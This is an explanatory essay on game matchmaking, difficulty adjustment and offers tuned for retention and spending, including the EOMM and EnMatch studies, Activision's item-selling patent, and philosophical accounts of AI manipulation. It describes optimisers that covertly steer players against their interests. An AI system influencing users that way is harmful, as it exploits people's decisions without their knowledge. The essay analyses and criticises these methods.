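# Game matchmaking, difficulty and offers tuned for engagement, and what they show about optimisers that work against users

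## How games are tuned to keep people playing, and when that counts as manipulation

Online games run partly on servers that the publisher controls. Software on these servers records what each player does and determines much of what happens next, such as which opponent a player meets, how hard the next level is, and which discount appears after a defeat. A publisher can tune that software for even contests, long playing sessions or sales. Players seldom know which goal the publisher has chosen, and one adjustment can serve several goals at once. This is largely why people disagree about whether such systems benefit players or exploit them.

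### Where the money comes from

For decades most publishers sold a game once, at a fixed price. Two other models now bring in much of the industry's income. A free-to-play game costs nothing to download and makes money when players buy items, virtual currency or faster progress, and in some games when they watch advertisements. A live-service game may be free or full price, but its publisher keeps adding content after release and charges for some of it.

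Electronic Arts, the American company behind the football series EA Sports FC, earned 71 percent of its net revenue from live services and related income in the year to March 2026, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). That was $5.4 billion, compared with $2.1 billion from selling full games (*EA Delivers Record Fiscal Year in Net Bookings and Operating Cash Flow*, 2026). The company's most popular live service is extra content for Ultimate Team, a mode in which players collect footballers and compete with the team they build.

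In free-to-play games, a small minority of players pay. Playtika, a large operator of mobile games, says in its *2025 Annual Report* that only 4.4 percent of its active users bought anything on an average day that year. The share who ever pay is larger, since different people pay on different days. Revenue came to 89 cents per active user per day. If nearly all of that came from purchases, the average buyer spent about $20 on a day when they bought something. The company lists among its business risks that it depends on a small percentage of users for most of its revenue.

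Under this model, players spend money after they have started playing, and only while they keep playing. Take-Two, another large publisher, reports a category called "recurrent consumer spending", which covers in-game purchases and in-game advertising and, in its words, comes from "ongoing consumer engagement". Simple arithmetic shows why publishers came to focus on retention. Suppose 5 percent of a game's remaining players quit for good each day. The average player then stays 20 days and, at 89 cents a day, brings in $17.80. If the publisher cuts the daily loss to 4 percent, the average stay rises to 25 days and the income to $22.25, a quarter more with no change in price. Real players do not leave at a constant rate, but keeping them longer still raises income. Players who never pay matter too, because they see the advertisements and give paying players someone to play against.

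Retention is also a plausible proxy for enjoyment, since people tend to leave games that bore them. But a log of return visits does not distinguish players who enjoy the game from those who come back out of habit, to protect what they have already spent, or to avoid losing a daily reward.

### Three levers

The first lever is the choice of opponent. Most competitive games estimate each player's skill with some descendant of the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives a forecast. In the common version, ignoring draws, the chance that player A beats player B is

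P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A has 1600 and B has 1400, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and A's chance is 1/1.32, or 76 percent. After the match both ratings move in proportion to the surprise. With a typical step size of 20 points, A gains about 5 for the expected win, while B would gain about 15 for an upset. Later systems added a measure of how uncertain each rating is and extended the method to teams. Skill-based matchmaking uses these forecasts to find pairs whose chances are close to even. Nothing in the formula favours even matches, though. A program that can find a player a 50 percent chance of winning can equally well find a 76 percent chance for someone who has just had a bad evening.

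Games can also adjust their difficulty to keep people playing. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, give the usual rationale, that people become absorbed in a task when it is neither frustratingly hard nor boringly easy. One simple method they describe divides the player's performance by the performance expected at that point in the game. A ratio near 1 means the difficulty suits the player. If the ratio drops below some threshold, such as 0.8, the game becomes easier, perhaps by making the next enemy drop a health potion. They recommend making changes during loading screens or while the player's character is dead, so that players don't notice. They treat this as good design, because a player who is aware of the adjustment has a worse experience.

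Third, games tune their offers by choosing what to sell, to whom, when and at what discount. Playtika tells investors that it delivers content and offers "at the right times" to turn players into payers and keep them paying.

### One loop

Publishers can tune matchmaking, difficulty and offers with the same four-step loop. The publisher logs players' behaviour, trains a model to predict a quantity such as churn or spending, has the software pick the action with the best predicted result, and then tests the new version on a random group of players.

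*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the prediction step with data from a popular Electronic Arts game. It counted players as having churned if they went a week without playing. Among players who had just lost three matches in a row, 5.1 percent churned, compared with between 2.6 and 2.7 percent of those who had lost two and then won one. The paper proposes that a matchmaker use such predictions to pair players so that as few as possible are likely to quit. It adds that the objective can be changed to time in the game "or even spending", a change that could leave the rest of the system as it was.

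Those churn figures are averages over players who happened to have those results. People who lose three times running may differ from other players in many ways, so we can't conclude from the figures that an arranged win would have kept anyone playing. The fourth step is therefore an A/B test, which assigns the new version to players at random. In *Experimentation in Gaming*, a guide for studios, Runge (2025) describes such tests of difficulty, matchmaking, prices and offers. He notes that free-to-play games suit them because their large audiences provide large samples. Matchmaking is hard to test because choosing one player's opponent also determines that opponent's match. One remedy he mentions is the switchback experiment, which moves a whole group of players back and forth between two versions instead of splitting the group.

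According to the guide, studios that release new events every week have at most a week to measure each one, so their tests will usually miss effects on players' welfare that take months to appear, such as regret over money spent. Runge also advises studios to use "subtle, incremental changes", because players resent differences that look unfair. This protects the experiment and the players' immersion, but it also makes players less likely to find out they are being tested.

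### What manipulation could mean

Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation, and software makes this harder because it may influence people in ways its designers never planned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing proposals along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence a person if doing so raises its reward in training. Software that a publisher trains to raise retention has this incentive almost by definition, because any change in players that brings them back improves its score. But the incentive is weak evidence of manipulation, because the system may have too little data, or too little power over people, to act on it. The time horizon also matters, because a system cannot make someone addicted in a single step but could change them gradually if it optimises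 over many steps.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on some objective. This implies nothing about whether the system is conscious. The condition is meant to exclude flukes, such as a harmful action that a learning system tries once at random. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but one approach they discuss is to ask whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For a matchmaker, one could ask whether it would still hand out easy wins after retraining on players who did not care about losing.

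Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. When people know about the influence, they count it as persuasion if people meaningfully assent to it and as coercion if they don't. It is unclear how much people have to know before influence stops being covert. A player may know that a matchmaker exists without knowing what it optimises or that it has just picked a weak opponent on purpose.

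They cite a counterfactual definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline, and for matchmaking it is not obvious whether that should be random opponents, equally skilled ones or something else. It also requires a judgement about which changes in a person are bad. Software that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn faster, for example, is meant to change what they believe.

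In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Manipulation can also cause economic loss, but they consider the damage to autonomy the deeper harm, since people cannot weigh an influence they do not know about.

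The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main objection to the view that manipulation is hidden influence, which is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Defenders of the view can reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. The same entry summarises the philosopher Michael Klenk's alternative, that a manipulator influences people while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. Engagement optimisers fit this description closely because they choose each action only by its predicted effect on engagement. But the definition may be too broad, since it would cover nearly every such system, including ones that players would gladly keep.

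Covertness is still central in recent technical work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, but that relying on it can sometimes be a mistake.

### A father who lets his daughter win

An everyday case shows how the proxy can fail. A father playing draughts with his six-year-old daughter deliberately misses some captures so that she wins about half the games. She believes she wins them by skill, and he does it because she would otherwise give up.

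The father has an incentive, since each blunder makes another game more likely, and he plainly has intent. He is also fully covert, and the method stops working as soon as his daughter notices. Harm is hard to find, because she plays more and probably learns more than she would if he won every time. So three of the four axes are present, but few people would object.

Susser and colleagues' definition arguably does count this as manipulation, because the influence is hidden and works through a child's inability to tell a staged mistake from a real one. It doesn't matter that she benefits, since the definition doesn't require harm. Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery disagree about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an early version by Robert Noggle, on which manipulation means trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that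 apply to them. Giving the girl an inflated view of her own skill would qualify. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the shortfall is typically not in the person's self-interest, and by that standard the father is probably not manipulating her.

Now suppose that he charges her a coin from her pocket money for every game. The blunders and the secrecy are the same, but most people's verdict changes. The difference is whose interest the blunders serve, which shows only when his interest conflicts with hers. An observer could not tell the two fathers apart early in the evening, but at bedtime the first stops playing, while the second has a reason to lose another game.

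The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists misdirection in games and athletic contests among the cases of manipulation that are plausibly not wrong at all. That covers an opponent's bluff, which every contestant expects, but it extends less easily to a publisher, because players take the publisher to be running the contest.

A workable definition of manipulation in such cases is influence that serves the influencer and is either covert or bypasses a person's judgement. By this definition, the father who charges is manipulative, and the one who does not mostly isn't. The definition doesn't depend on harm, so a manipulative system could still leave its users better off, and an entirely open one could leave them worse off.

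### The ladder of evidence

Public knowledge of these systems comes from sources of very unequal strength. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A patent. It establishes that a company worked out a method and paid to protect it. Companies patent many things that they never build.
2. A simulation. It estimates what a method would do if the underlying model of players is right. Chen and colleagues used records of real matches, but tested their matchmaker on simulated players.
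3. A company statement. It can confirm or deny that a system exists, but the company chooses the wording, often with investors or a court in mind. Playtika's remark about well-timed offers belongs here.
4. A randomised test on users. It measures an effect on real people, for the outcomes that the company recorded and for as long as the test ran.
5. Confirmed long-term use. Documents, code or detailed disclosures establish that the system ran for months or years as part of the ordinary product.

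The order is not strict, since a detailed admission can be stronger evidence than a small test. The ladder also ranks only the evidence that a system acted on people, not how manipulative the system is, so the strongest evidence can concern a harmless system and a patent can describe a thoroughly manipulative one.

Most of the public evidence is on the lower rungs, and Carroll and colleagues explain why in their discussion of recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos. Outsiders can rarely study a live system without its owner's permission, and owners rarely give it because the findings might damage their reputation. The same incentive affects what companies choose to publish. A studio has much less reason to report a test in which players stayed longer and regretted it than one in which they stayed longer and were happier.

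## Electronic Arts' matchmaking that minimises quitting

The name "engagement-optimised matchmaking" comes from a paper that Chen and colleagues presented at a web research conference in April 2017. Four of the seven authors worked at Electronic Arts, and the lead author did the work there as an intern. They object that skill-based matchmaking treats an even match as the best match for everybody. A cautious player protecting his rank among friends will react differently to an equally skilled opponent than a risk-taker who enjoys hard matches, and the same person may want something different after three straight defeats. Their matchmaker therefore scores each possible pairing by how likely the two players are to quit.

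### Players as points, pairings as lines

Take everyone who is waiting for a one-against-one match at some moment. Draw a point for each player and a line between every two points. On each line write the chance that the first player quits after meeting the second, plus the chance that the second quits after meeting the first. A matchmaking decision is a choice of lines that gives every point exactly one, and the best decision is the one with the smallest total. In symbols, the matchmaker looks for the set of pairs M that minimises

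Σ over pairs (i, j) in M of [ c(s_i, s_j) + c(s_j, s_i) ]

Here s_i is player i's state, which includes their skill, recent results and how often they play, and c(s_i, s_j) is the probability that i churns after a match with j.

Mathematicians call this problem minimum-weight perfect matching. Choosing the lowest-risk pair first can leave the other players in high-risk pairs. Suppose Ann and Bob have a combined churn risk of 5 percent, but pairing them leaves Cal and Dee, whose combined risk is 15 percent, for a total of 20. If Ann with Cal and Bob with Dee have a risk of 8 percent each, the second arrangement is better because its total is only 16. With 100 players there are about 3 × 10^78 ways to pair everyone, far too many to check individually. The mathematician Jack Edmonds found a fast method in 1965, and the running time of later versions grows at worst with the cube of the number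 of players.

Estimating the numbers on the lines is harder. A model that took in both players' full histories would need much more data, so Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent affects a player's decision to quit only through the result. Once we know that Ann lost, it makes no further difference whom she lost to. The cost of a pair then splits into two factors:

cost of (i, j) ≈ Σ over outcomes o of Pr(o | both skills) × [ c(s_i, o) + c(s_j, o′) ]

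where o is a win, loss or draw for i, and o′ is the same result from j's side. A rating system supplies the probability of each outcome, and an ordinary churn model supplies the chance of quitting given that outcome.

This shortcut treats a narrow loss to an equal opponent the same as a heavy loss to a far better one. The churn model's inputs include the goal difference in each of the player's last ten matches, but for the match being arranged they include only whether it is a win, loss or draw. The calculation assigns no value to close contests, which are the main benefit of skill-based matchmaking.

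### When even matches are best, and when they are worst

The paper's main theoretical result concerns a simplified player whose chance of quitting, c, depends only on how the next match ends. The two players' chances of quitting add up to c(Win) + c(Lose) if one of them wins, and 2c(Draw) if they draw. If c(Win) + c(Lose) is greater than 2c(Draw), the matchmaker should arrange as many draws as it can, which means pairing equally skilled players, assuming they draw more often than unequal ones. If c(Win) + c(Lose) is less than 2c(Draw), pairing equally skilled players is the worst policy. If the result doesn't affect whether players quit, random pairing does as well as any other policy.

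Chen and colleagues take this as an explanation of why skill-based matchmaking is popular and as a warning to studios that haven't checked their data. But the result only matters if evenly matched players draw more often, and in the game they studied they hardly did. The correlation between draws and the skill gap was −0.05, and around 20 percent of matches ended level whatever the gap. Their simulation therefore fixed the chance of a draw at 20 percent. With a fixed draw rate, every possible pairing of these simplified players leads to the same expected quitting, so even matches are neither best nor worst. In that game, any advantage over skill-based matchmaking has to come from a win mattering more to some players than to others.

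### A worked example with four players

The paper's churn figures for real players show how this works. Ignoring draws, suppose two players have each just lost twice and two others have each just won twice. Their chances of stopping for a week after the next match are as follows.

| Last two results | Churn after a win | Churn after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two losses | about 2.65% | 5.1% |
| Two wins | 3.7% | 4.9% |

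If the matchmaker pairs the two players on losing streaks with each other and the two on winning streaks with each other, each match has one winner and one loser. The risks of quitting add up to 2.65 + 5.1 = 7.75 for the losing-streak pair and 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 for the winning-streak pair, a total of 16.35.

Suppose each losing-streak player is instead paired with a winning-streak player and has probability p of winning. If the losing-streak player wins, the pair's combined risk of quitting is 2.65 + 4.9 = 7.55. Otherwise it is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. The expected risk is therefore 8.8 − 1.25p for one pair and 17.6 − 2.5p for both. At p = 0.5 the total is 16.35, the same as before. Mixing lowers the total only when p is above 0.5, so the whole gain comes from uneven games.

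The reason is that a match between two people produces one win and one loss, so the matchmaker can only move wins from one player to another. A win in place of a loss lowers the risk of quitting by 2.45 points for someone who has been losing, but by only 1.2 points for someone who has been winning. Moving a win from the second player to the first therefore lowers their combined risk by 1.25 points.

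With a rating gap that gives the losing-streak player a 76 percent chance of winning, the total across the four players falls by 0.65 points to 15.7, or about 0.16 points each. The losing-streak players' average risk drops from 3.9 to 3.2 percent, while that of the winning-streak players rises from 4.3 to 4.6 percent. Unlike a father who loses at draughts on purpose, this kind of matchmaker helps one player by making another more likely to lose.

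To have a better than even chance of winning, a player on a losing run must be stronger than the opponent. The system therefore pairs good players who have been losing with weaker players who have been winning. A weak player on a losing run gets help only if an even weaker player is waiting, so the weakest player in the pool gets none.

### The simulation

To estimate the effect at scale, Chen and colleagues collected 36.9 million one-on-one matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They used these to compute each player's skill and fit the churn model. They had defined churn as a week without playing in the table of streaks, but in the simulation they defined it as eight hours without another match, which for most people just means they have finished playing for the evening.

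Each round of the simulation drew a pool of 100 to 500 players from the recorded data and paired them by one of four methods. As a check, the "worst" method pairs players to maximise predicted churn. The simulation then sampled match results from the skill model and each player's decision to stop from the churn model. It ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size. The table gives the average number of players who kept playing, and its last column compares EOMM with skill-based matching.

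| Players in the pool | Worst | Skill-based | Random | EOMM | EOMM against skill-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.50 | 52.52 | 51.81 | 51.90 | −1.2% |
| 200 | 103.39 | 103.96 | 103.97 | 104.24 | +0.3% |
| 300 | 154.57 | 156.05 | 156.09 | 157.50 | +0.9% |
| 400 | 206.65 | 207.43 | 207.09 | 209.37 | +0.9% |
| 500 | 258.21 | 259.24 | 259.65 | 261.19 | +0.8% |

(The paper's own text gives 1.1 and 0.6 percent for the two largest pools, but those match the gains over random pairing.)

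These effects are small. In a pool of 500, the method designed to drive out as many players as possible lost only three more than the method designed to keep them. About 48 percent of players stopped after any given match, and their opponent had very little effect on whether they did.

The gains are also partly a result of the test's design. The same churn model was used to choose the pairings and then to determine who quit, so EOMM was bound to look good to the extent that it minimised the total churn risk the model predicted. Chen and colleagues checked the model's forecasts against real quitting and found a close fit for most of the range. But they used matches from the ordinary matchmaker, so the check is weak evidence of how players would respond to matches arranged to reduce quitting.

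When the same model picks the matches and simulates the quitting, EOMM can't do worse on average than any rival facing the same pools, so it is puzzling that skill-based matching came out ahead in the pool of 100. The paper suggests that small pools are noisier and that more rounds might help. But over 10,000 rounds, chance should shift the difference between two methods by only about 0.07 players, and the actual difference is 0.62. Probably something else differed between the runs, such as the sample of players. Its effect was about as large as the gains in the bigger pools, which makes those gains harder to trust. The paper's headline average of 0.7 percent excludes the pool of 100, and including it lowers the average to 0.3 percent.

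According to the paper, for people who play 20 matches within eight hours, EOMM would retain 15 percent more players than skill-based matching, because a 0.7 percent gain per match compounds to 1.007 to the power of 20, or about 1.15. The arithmetic is right, but very few players would still be playing by then. If 52 percent carry on after each match, the share left after 20 matches is 0.52 to the power of 20, or about two in a million, and adding 15 percent still leaves about two in a million. Total play is a better measure. At 52 percent, the average session lasts 1 / (1 − 0.52) = 2.08 matches. Raising the 52 percent by 0.7 percent of itself makes it 2.10, a gain of about 0.8 percent.

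Real players differ, and those who play 20 matches in an evening surely have a much lower chance of stopping after each match than 48 percent. They may also respond quite differently to easier opponents, and we can learn little about that from an average over all players.

### NetEase tries it on players

The graph method works only for one-on-one matches. Fuxi AI Lab, a research group at the Chinese publisher NetEase, noted this limit when it wrote a small working copy of EOMM. In a team game, a player's experience depends on team-mates as well as opponents, and a single line between two players in the graph can't represent both. *EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to teams and, unlike the Electronic Arts paper, tested it on people.

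Wang and colleagues began with records from a three-against-three game whose simple matchmaker had produced both teams of equals and teams of one strong player with two weak ones. The mixed teams sent 19 percent more chat messages than teams of equals when they won and 7 percent more when they lost, and their members gave each other more upvotes. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign of better collaboration. The upvotes support that reading, but the chat is doubtful evidence. Teams of equals sent nearly 80 percent more messages when they lost than when they won, and losing teams also gave more downvotes, so some of the chat was presumably blame.

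In the records, quitting also varied with a player's role. After three straight defeats, 8.4 percent of those who had played the main role each time quit, compared with 6.2 percent of those who had played in support. After three straight wins, support players quit more often, at 5.9 percent compared with 4.9 percent of main players. Churn was fairly low among players who had a variety of results and roles, and the paper's matchmaking method is meant to produce that variety.

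EnMatch first trains a neural network to predict whether each player in a proposed match will start another match within 30 minutes. A second network then picks the players for a match one at a time, and a search procedure swaps some of them to see whether this raises the predicted number who will play again. The second network learns by trial and error, with the first network's prediction as its reward. Studios can add rules, such as never matching players more than three skill tiers apart. The system has to choose a match within about 300 milliseconds because players are waiting.

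Predicting who will stay is difficult even with good data. Given one player who carried on and one who stopped, the type of churn model EOMM uses correctly identified which had stopped 61 percent of the time in a basketball game and 68 percent of the time in a role-playing game. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. EnMatch's model was right 68 and 77 percent of the time, respectively.

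Wang and colleagues then ran a two-week A/B test in both games, giving each algorithm the same share of traffic and counting the matches people played. They emphasise that EnMatch beat the next-best method by 1.6 percent in the basketball game and 7.2 percent in the role-playing game, but those methods were already tuned for engagement. The results for GloMatch, an older algorithm, are more telling because they ran one version that aimed at fair matches and another that aimed at engagement. In the basketball game, the fair version produced 195,993 matches and the engagement version 214,973, or 9.7 percent more. In the role-playing game, the difference was 8.5 percent. The same switch increased matches under another algorithm, OptMatch, by 10.8 percent in the basketball game and 8.5 percent in the role-playing game. EnMatch produced 12.6 and 16.3 percent more matches, respectively, than the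 better of the two fair versions.

These effects are far larger than the Electronic Arts simulation predicted, and they come from real players, but they are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report no margins of error. More matches need not mean more time in the game, because lopsided matches may end sooner. A matchmaker that can draw on several skill tiers may also fill matches faster, and players who wait less will fit in more matches even if they enjoy each one no more. Wang and colleagues conclude that engagement-oriented matchmaking is meaningful in the long term, but a two-week test can't establish that. The test also doesn't show that EnMatch became either game's regular matchmaker.

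*How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?* (linxiagong, 2025), a post by a matchmaking researcher, gives a reason to worry about measuring retention over short periods. It describes work from 2017 to 2021 in which certain patterns of wins and losses seemed to bring players back on the same day. Later research found that a sudden win after a losing streak often reduced retention, perhaps because a player who has finally won feels free to stop. An optimiser that followed such data would keep players on losing streaks losing. The post calls the result "rage retention" and says that it always ends in quitting. The finding about wins after losing streaks conflicts with the Electronic Arts figures, where a win after two losses went with some of the lowest churn. The two results may come from different games, and they certainly measure retention over different periods. Two studios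 could train the same software on the same players and get opposite policies if one measured return within an hour and the other within a week.

linxiagong suggests a remedy that blurs the line between the two kinds of matchmaking. The system keeps a short-term rating alongside the long-term one and, after several losses, cuts the short-term rating sharply until the player wins. The player gets easier opponents, much as EOMM might have arranged, but the justification is that people have bad days and that an even match should reflect today's form. From outside, the two systems would be hard to tell apart.

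### Chess, and a plan that looks further ahead

EOMM treats each round separately, so it doesn't account for how one round's matches affect later rounds. Giving one player a win now, for example, may leave another player one defeat from quitting. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Mingliu Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei in *Management Science*, takes these later effects into account. (Mingliu Chen is not the Zhengxing Chen of the Electronic Arts paper.)

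The basic model has strong players and weak players. The strong always beat the weak, equals win half their matches, and anyone who loses twice in a row leaves for good. Under skill-based matchmaking, which pairs equals, let v_w be the expected number of further rounds for a player who won their last match, and v_l the same for one who lost it. A player who won is certain to stay for one more round, which they are equally likely to win or lose, so v_w = 1 + ½v_w + ½v_l. A player who lost has an even chance of leaving at once, so v_l = ½ + ½v_w. The solution is v_w = 5 and v_l = 3.

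A better policy pairs strong players who have just lost with weak players who have just won. The strong player wins and stays, and the weak player also stays because this is only a first loss. Skill-based matchmaking would have given the strong player an even chance of losing a second time in a row. As in the four-player example, the policy gives wins to strong players who have been losing.

The optimal policy is sometimes harsher than that. When there are enough weak players, it also pairs strong players who have just lost with weak players who have just lost, and the weak player is then certain to quit. Pairing each with an equal would also lose one player on average, but that player might be a strong one. Strong players are scarce and useful for later matches, so the policy sacrifices the weak one. A policy that maximises total engagement over time can therefore work against identifiable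 players.

Such planning can increase play by up to 50 percent "under certain theoretical conditions", according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), a press release from the association that publishes the journal. The online appendix of Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei gives the conditions for the two-level model. The game must begin with only strong players who have just lost and weak players who have just won, in equal numbers. Skill-based matchmaking then yields 3 + 5 = 8 rounds of play per pair, and the best policy yields 12. If strong players don't always beat weak ones, the maximum gain can only fall, and it reaches zero when they win half the time.

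The more realistic figure comes from 5.4 million matches on Lichess, a free chess site. The researchers used past games to estimate how losing affects quitting, allowing for many skill levels and for players who remember several matches. They calculated, without a live test, that the best policy would raise engagement by 4 to 6 percent over skill-based matchmaking. For other starting populations, reported in the appendix, the gains ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 percent. A simple rule that plans only one match ahead and breaks ties carefully came within about 0.3 percentage points of the optimum each time, so planning further ahead adds little to what an EOMM-like system could do.

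Random pairing did 1.5 to 7.8 percent worse than skill-based pairing in these calculations, whereas the two nearly tied in the Electronic Arts simulation. The chess model puts much more weight on losing streaks, and random pairing gives weak players long ones. But losing may not be the only reason chess players stop. Avoyan, Khubulashvili and Mekerishvili (2025) studied an online chess platform and found two types of players, one more likely to stop after a loss and the other after a win.

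The appendix also shows that total engagement is finite under any policy, because everyone in the model eventually leaves. It notes that this result overturns the intuition of exponential growth conjectured in the EOMM paper.

Xiao Lei, a co-author, says in the press release that good policies can extend participation "without sacrificing overall balance". That is hard to reconcile with the basic model, in which a pairing improves on skill-based matchmaking only if the weaker player has no chance of winning.

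### Bots and paying players

When a matchmaker pairs only people, every win requires another player to lose. Bots, which are opponents controlled by the software, remove this limit because they don't quit when they lose. In a model by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, a studio can match some recent losers with bots, and those players' chance of leaving afterwards depends on how common bots are. They prove that a studio with optimal matchmaking never needs a larger share of bots than one with skill-based matchmaking. The size of the reduction in bots is less certain. An early summary of the work (Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) reports 15 percent on chess data, while the abstract of the published *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* reports 3 percent.

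Pay-to-win means selling players an advantage in the game. In the model, some weak players who have just lost pay for a subscription that makes them strong. If there are already at least as many strong players as weak ones, this reduces total engagement, and the publisher gains only if the subscription brings in enough money to make up for it. If nearly everyone is weak, engagement can rise, because the matchmaker then has some strong players to place in matches. According to the 2022 summary, weak players who don't pay are sometimes "better off" as well. The model measures only how long people play and what they pay, so this can mean little more than that they stay longer.

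The pay-to-win model also shows what can happen when a studio includes spending in the objective, an option Chen and colleagues had left open. When the objective counts subscription revenue as well as engagement, the best policy gives easy wins to strong paying players before it gives them to strong non-paying players with the same recent result.

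## Activision's patent for matchmaking that sells items

In the pay-to-win model, money affects matchmaking only because subscribers are worth keeping. Activision, the American publisher of the shooting series Call of Duty, patented a more direct method, in which the matchmaker groups players in order to sell a particular item. US patent 9,789,406, by the inventors Marr, Kaplan and Lewis (2017), is titled *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, where microtransactions are small in-game purchases. Activision applied for the patent in May 2015 and received it in October 2017.

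### What the patent covers

A patent's numbered claims define what the owner can stop others from doing. Claim 1 covers a computer that takes four steps:

1. It identifies an item that may interest a player who doesn't have it.
2. It finds a second player who has the item.
3. It puts the two in the same game because of that interest and that possession.
4. It records in the first player's profile whether they bought the item.

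In narrower claims, the second player may be more skilled than the first, and the item may be one the company is promoting. In the inventors' main example, a junior player who wants to become an expert sniper is matched with a highly skilled sniper, and may then buy the same rifle.

After a player buys an item, the system in claim 2 looks for a later game that suits the item and places the player in it. If the item is a weapon, the system picks a game where the weapon works very well, so that the player thinks the money was well spent. The inventors expect this to encourage more purchases.

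Only the first step needs a model of what the player wants, and the model can be crude. It may be a preference that the player stated, or one that the software inferred from past games, such as for playing sniper. Claim 1 also lets the system disregard preferences and pick an item that is useful on a particular level, such as a level the player keeps failing. To find an owner, the system searches other players' inventories. To reward the purchase afterwards, it needs data on where the rifle works well, but almost none about the buyer. The fourth step lets the system adjust after a failure, so a player who doesn't buy will get different marketing next time.

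The application, also titled *System and Method for Driving Microtransactions in Multiplayer Video Games*, originally had the computer match the players "to encourage purchase of the in-game item by the first player". The granted version of claim 1 drops those words and adds the profile update. Its opening still mentions driving microtransactions, but its steps no longer include a purpose for the match. An engineer who saw only the running code might see that the matchmaker considers inventories but have to guess why.

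In the patent, the expert can be a team-mate as well as an opponent, and the game after a purchase has to suit the item. That game will often be easier, but it need not be. The patent is therefore less specific than the common description of it as a way to make matches hard until a player pays and easy afterwards.

### One score for enjoyment and revenue

The sales method uses an ordinary scoring system. The matchmaker rates each possible group of players from 0 to 10 on several variables, multiplies each rating by a weight, and adds the results. In one example from Marr and colleagues, a group gets 8 for connection speed, 2 for team composition and 9 for skill, with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The total is 0.8 + 1.0 + 3.6 = 5.4. To match the sniper with the novice, the system changes a rating or a weight until their group scores well enough. If the pass mark were 6, the group in the example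 would fail, but moving 0.2 of the weight from team composition to skill would raise the same group's score to 6.8.

Much of the patent is about giving players games they enjoy. After each game, the system estimates how satisfied the players were from signs such as how long they played, whether anyone quit early, how lopsided the game was, and their pulse or facial expressions. It can check these signs against survey answers and keep the ones that agree, whereas EOMM only minimises quitting. The inventors would rather give every player a good game than 80 percent a great one and 20 percent a bad one. They would also give a player on a losing streak weaker opponents or stronger team-mates.

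But the same quality score can include "business factors" such as the revenue from a game or the number of advertisements shown. Suppose enjoyment and revenue each count for half. A game that scores 4 for enjoyment and 10 for revenue then gets 7, while a game that scores 8 for enjoyment and 4 for revenue gets 6. A matchmaker that learns from the total will arrange more games of the first kind, and its engineers will see the quality score rise even though players enjoy those games less.

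Whether the sales method is manipulative depends largely on what players know. A rifle might win 60 percent of duels on open maps and 40 percent on cramped ones. If both kinds of map are equally common, the rifle wins half its duels, but a buyer whom the system sends to open maps will see it win 60 percent. Customers expect shops to display goods in a flattering light, but players have no reason to think that the system chose the map to suit their new rifle. Using the method secretly would meet the working definition of manipulation even if the buyer enjoyed the games. The method doesn't have to be secret, though. The patent describes a screen on which players can see match scores and adjust some weights, and a publisher could openly offer buyers a few games that suit their new weapon.

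### What Activision and Bungie denied

When the patent became news, Activision called it "an exploratory patent" by a research team working independently of its game studios, as Gwaltney (2017) reported in *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*. The company added that the patent "has not been implemented in-game". Bungie made Destiny 2, which Activision published at the time. Its community manager, David Dague, said, "None of this functionality appears in Destiny", according to Kotaku's *Activision Patents Matchmaking That Encourages Players To Buy Microtransactions* (2017). He confirmed that this included Destiny 2, according to PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy stuff*. Dague presumably meant the sales method, since the patent also describes matching by skill and connection speed, which is common in online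 shooters.

Activision's statement covers all its games, but only up to October 2017. A later statement is more useful because it describes a working matchmaker. Call of Duty's *An Inside Look at Matchmaking* (2024) lists the factors that the series uses in its standard multiplayer mode, including connection, waiting time, skill and recently played maps. The list does not include items, and the page adds that money spent does not "in any way, shape or form, factor into matchmaking". If that is accurate, it rules out claim 2, and also claim 1 wherever players pay for the items. This is still the company's own account, but it is specific enough that a leaked document or a former employee could disprove it.

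### Thirteen patents for in-game sales

*Unfair play?* (King, Delfabbro and colleagues, 2019), a review led from the University of Adelaide, examined Activision's method alongside similar ones. The researchers searched Google Patents for documents containing both "microtransaction" and "game" and got 429 results. They discarded 401 after reading the titles, mostly because these concerned technical matters such as payment security, and another 15 because they closely resembled others, which left 13.

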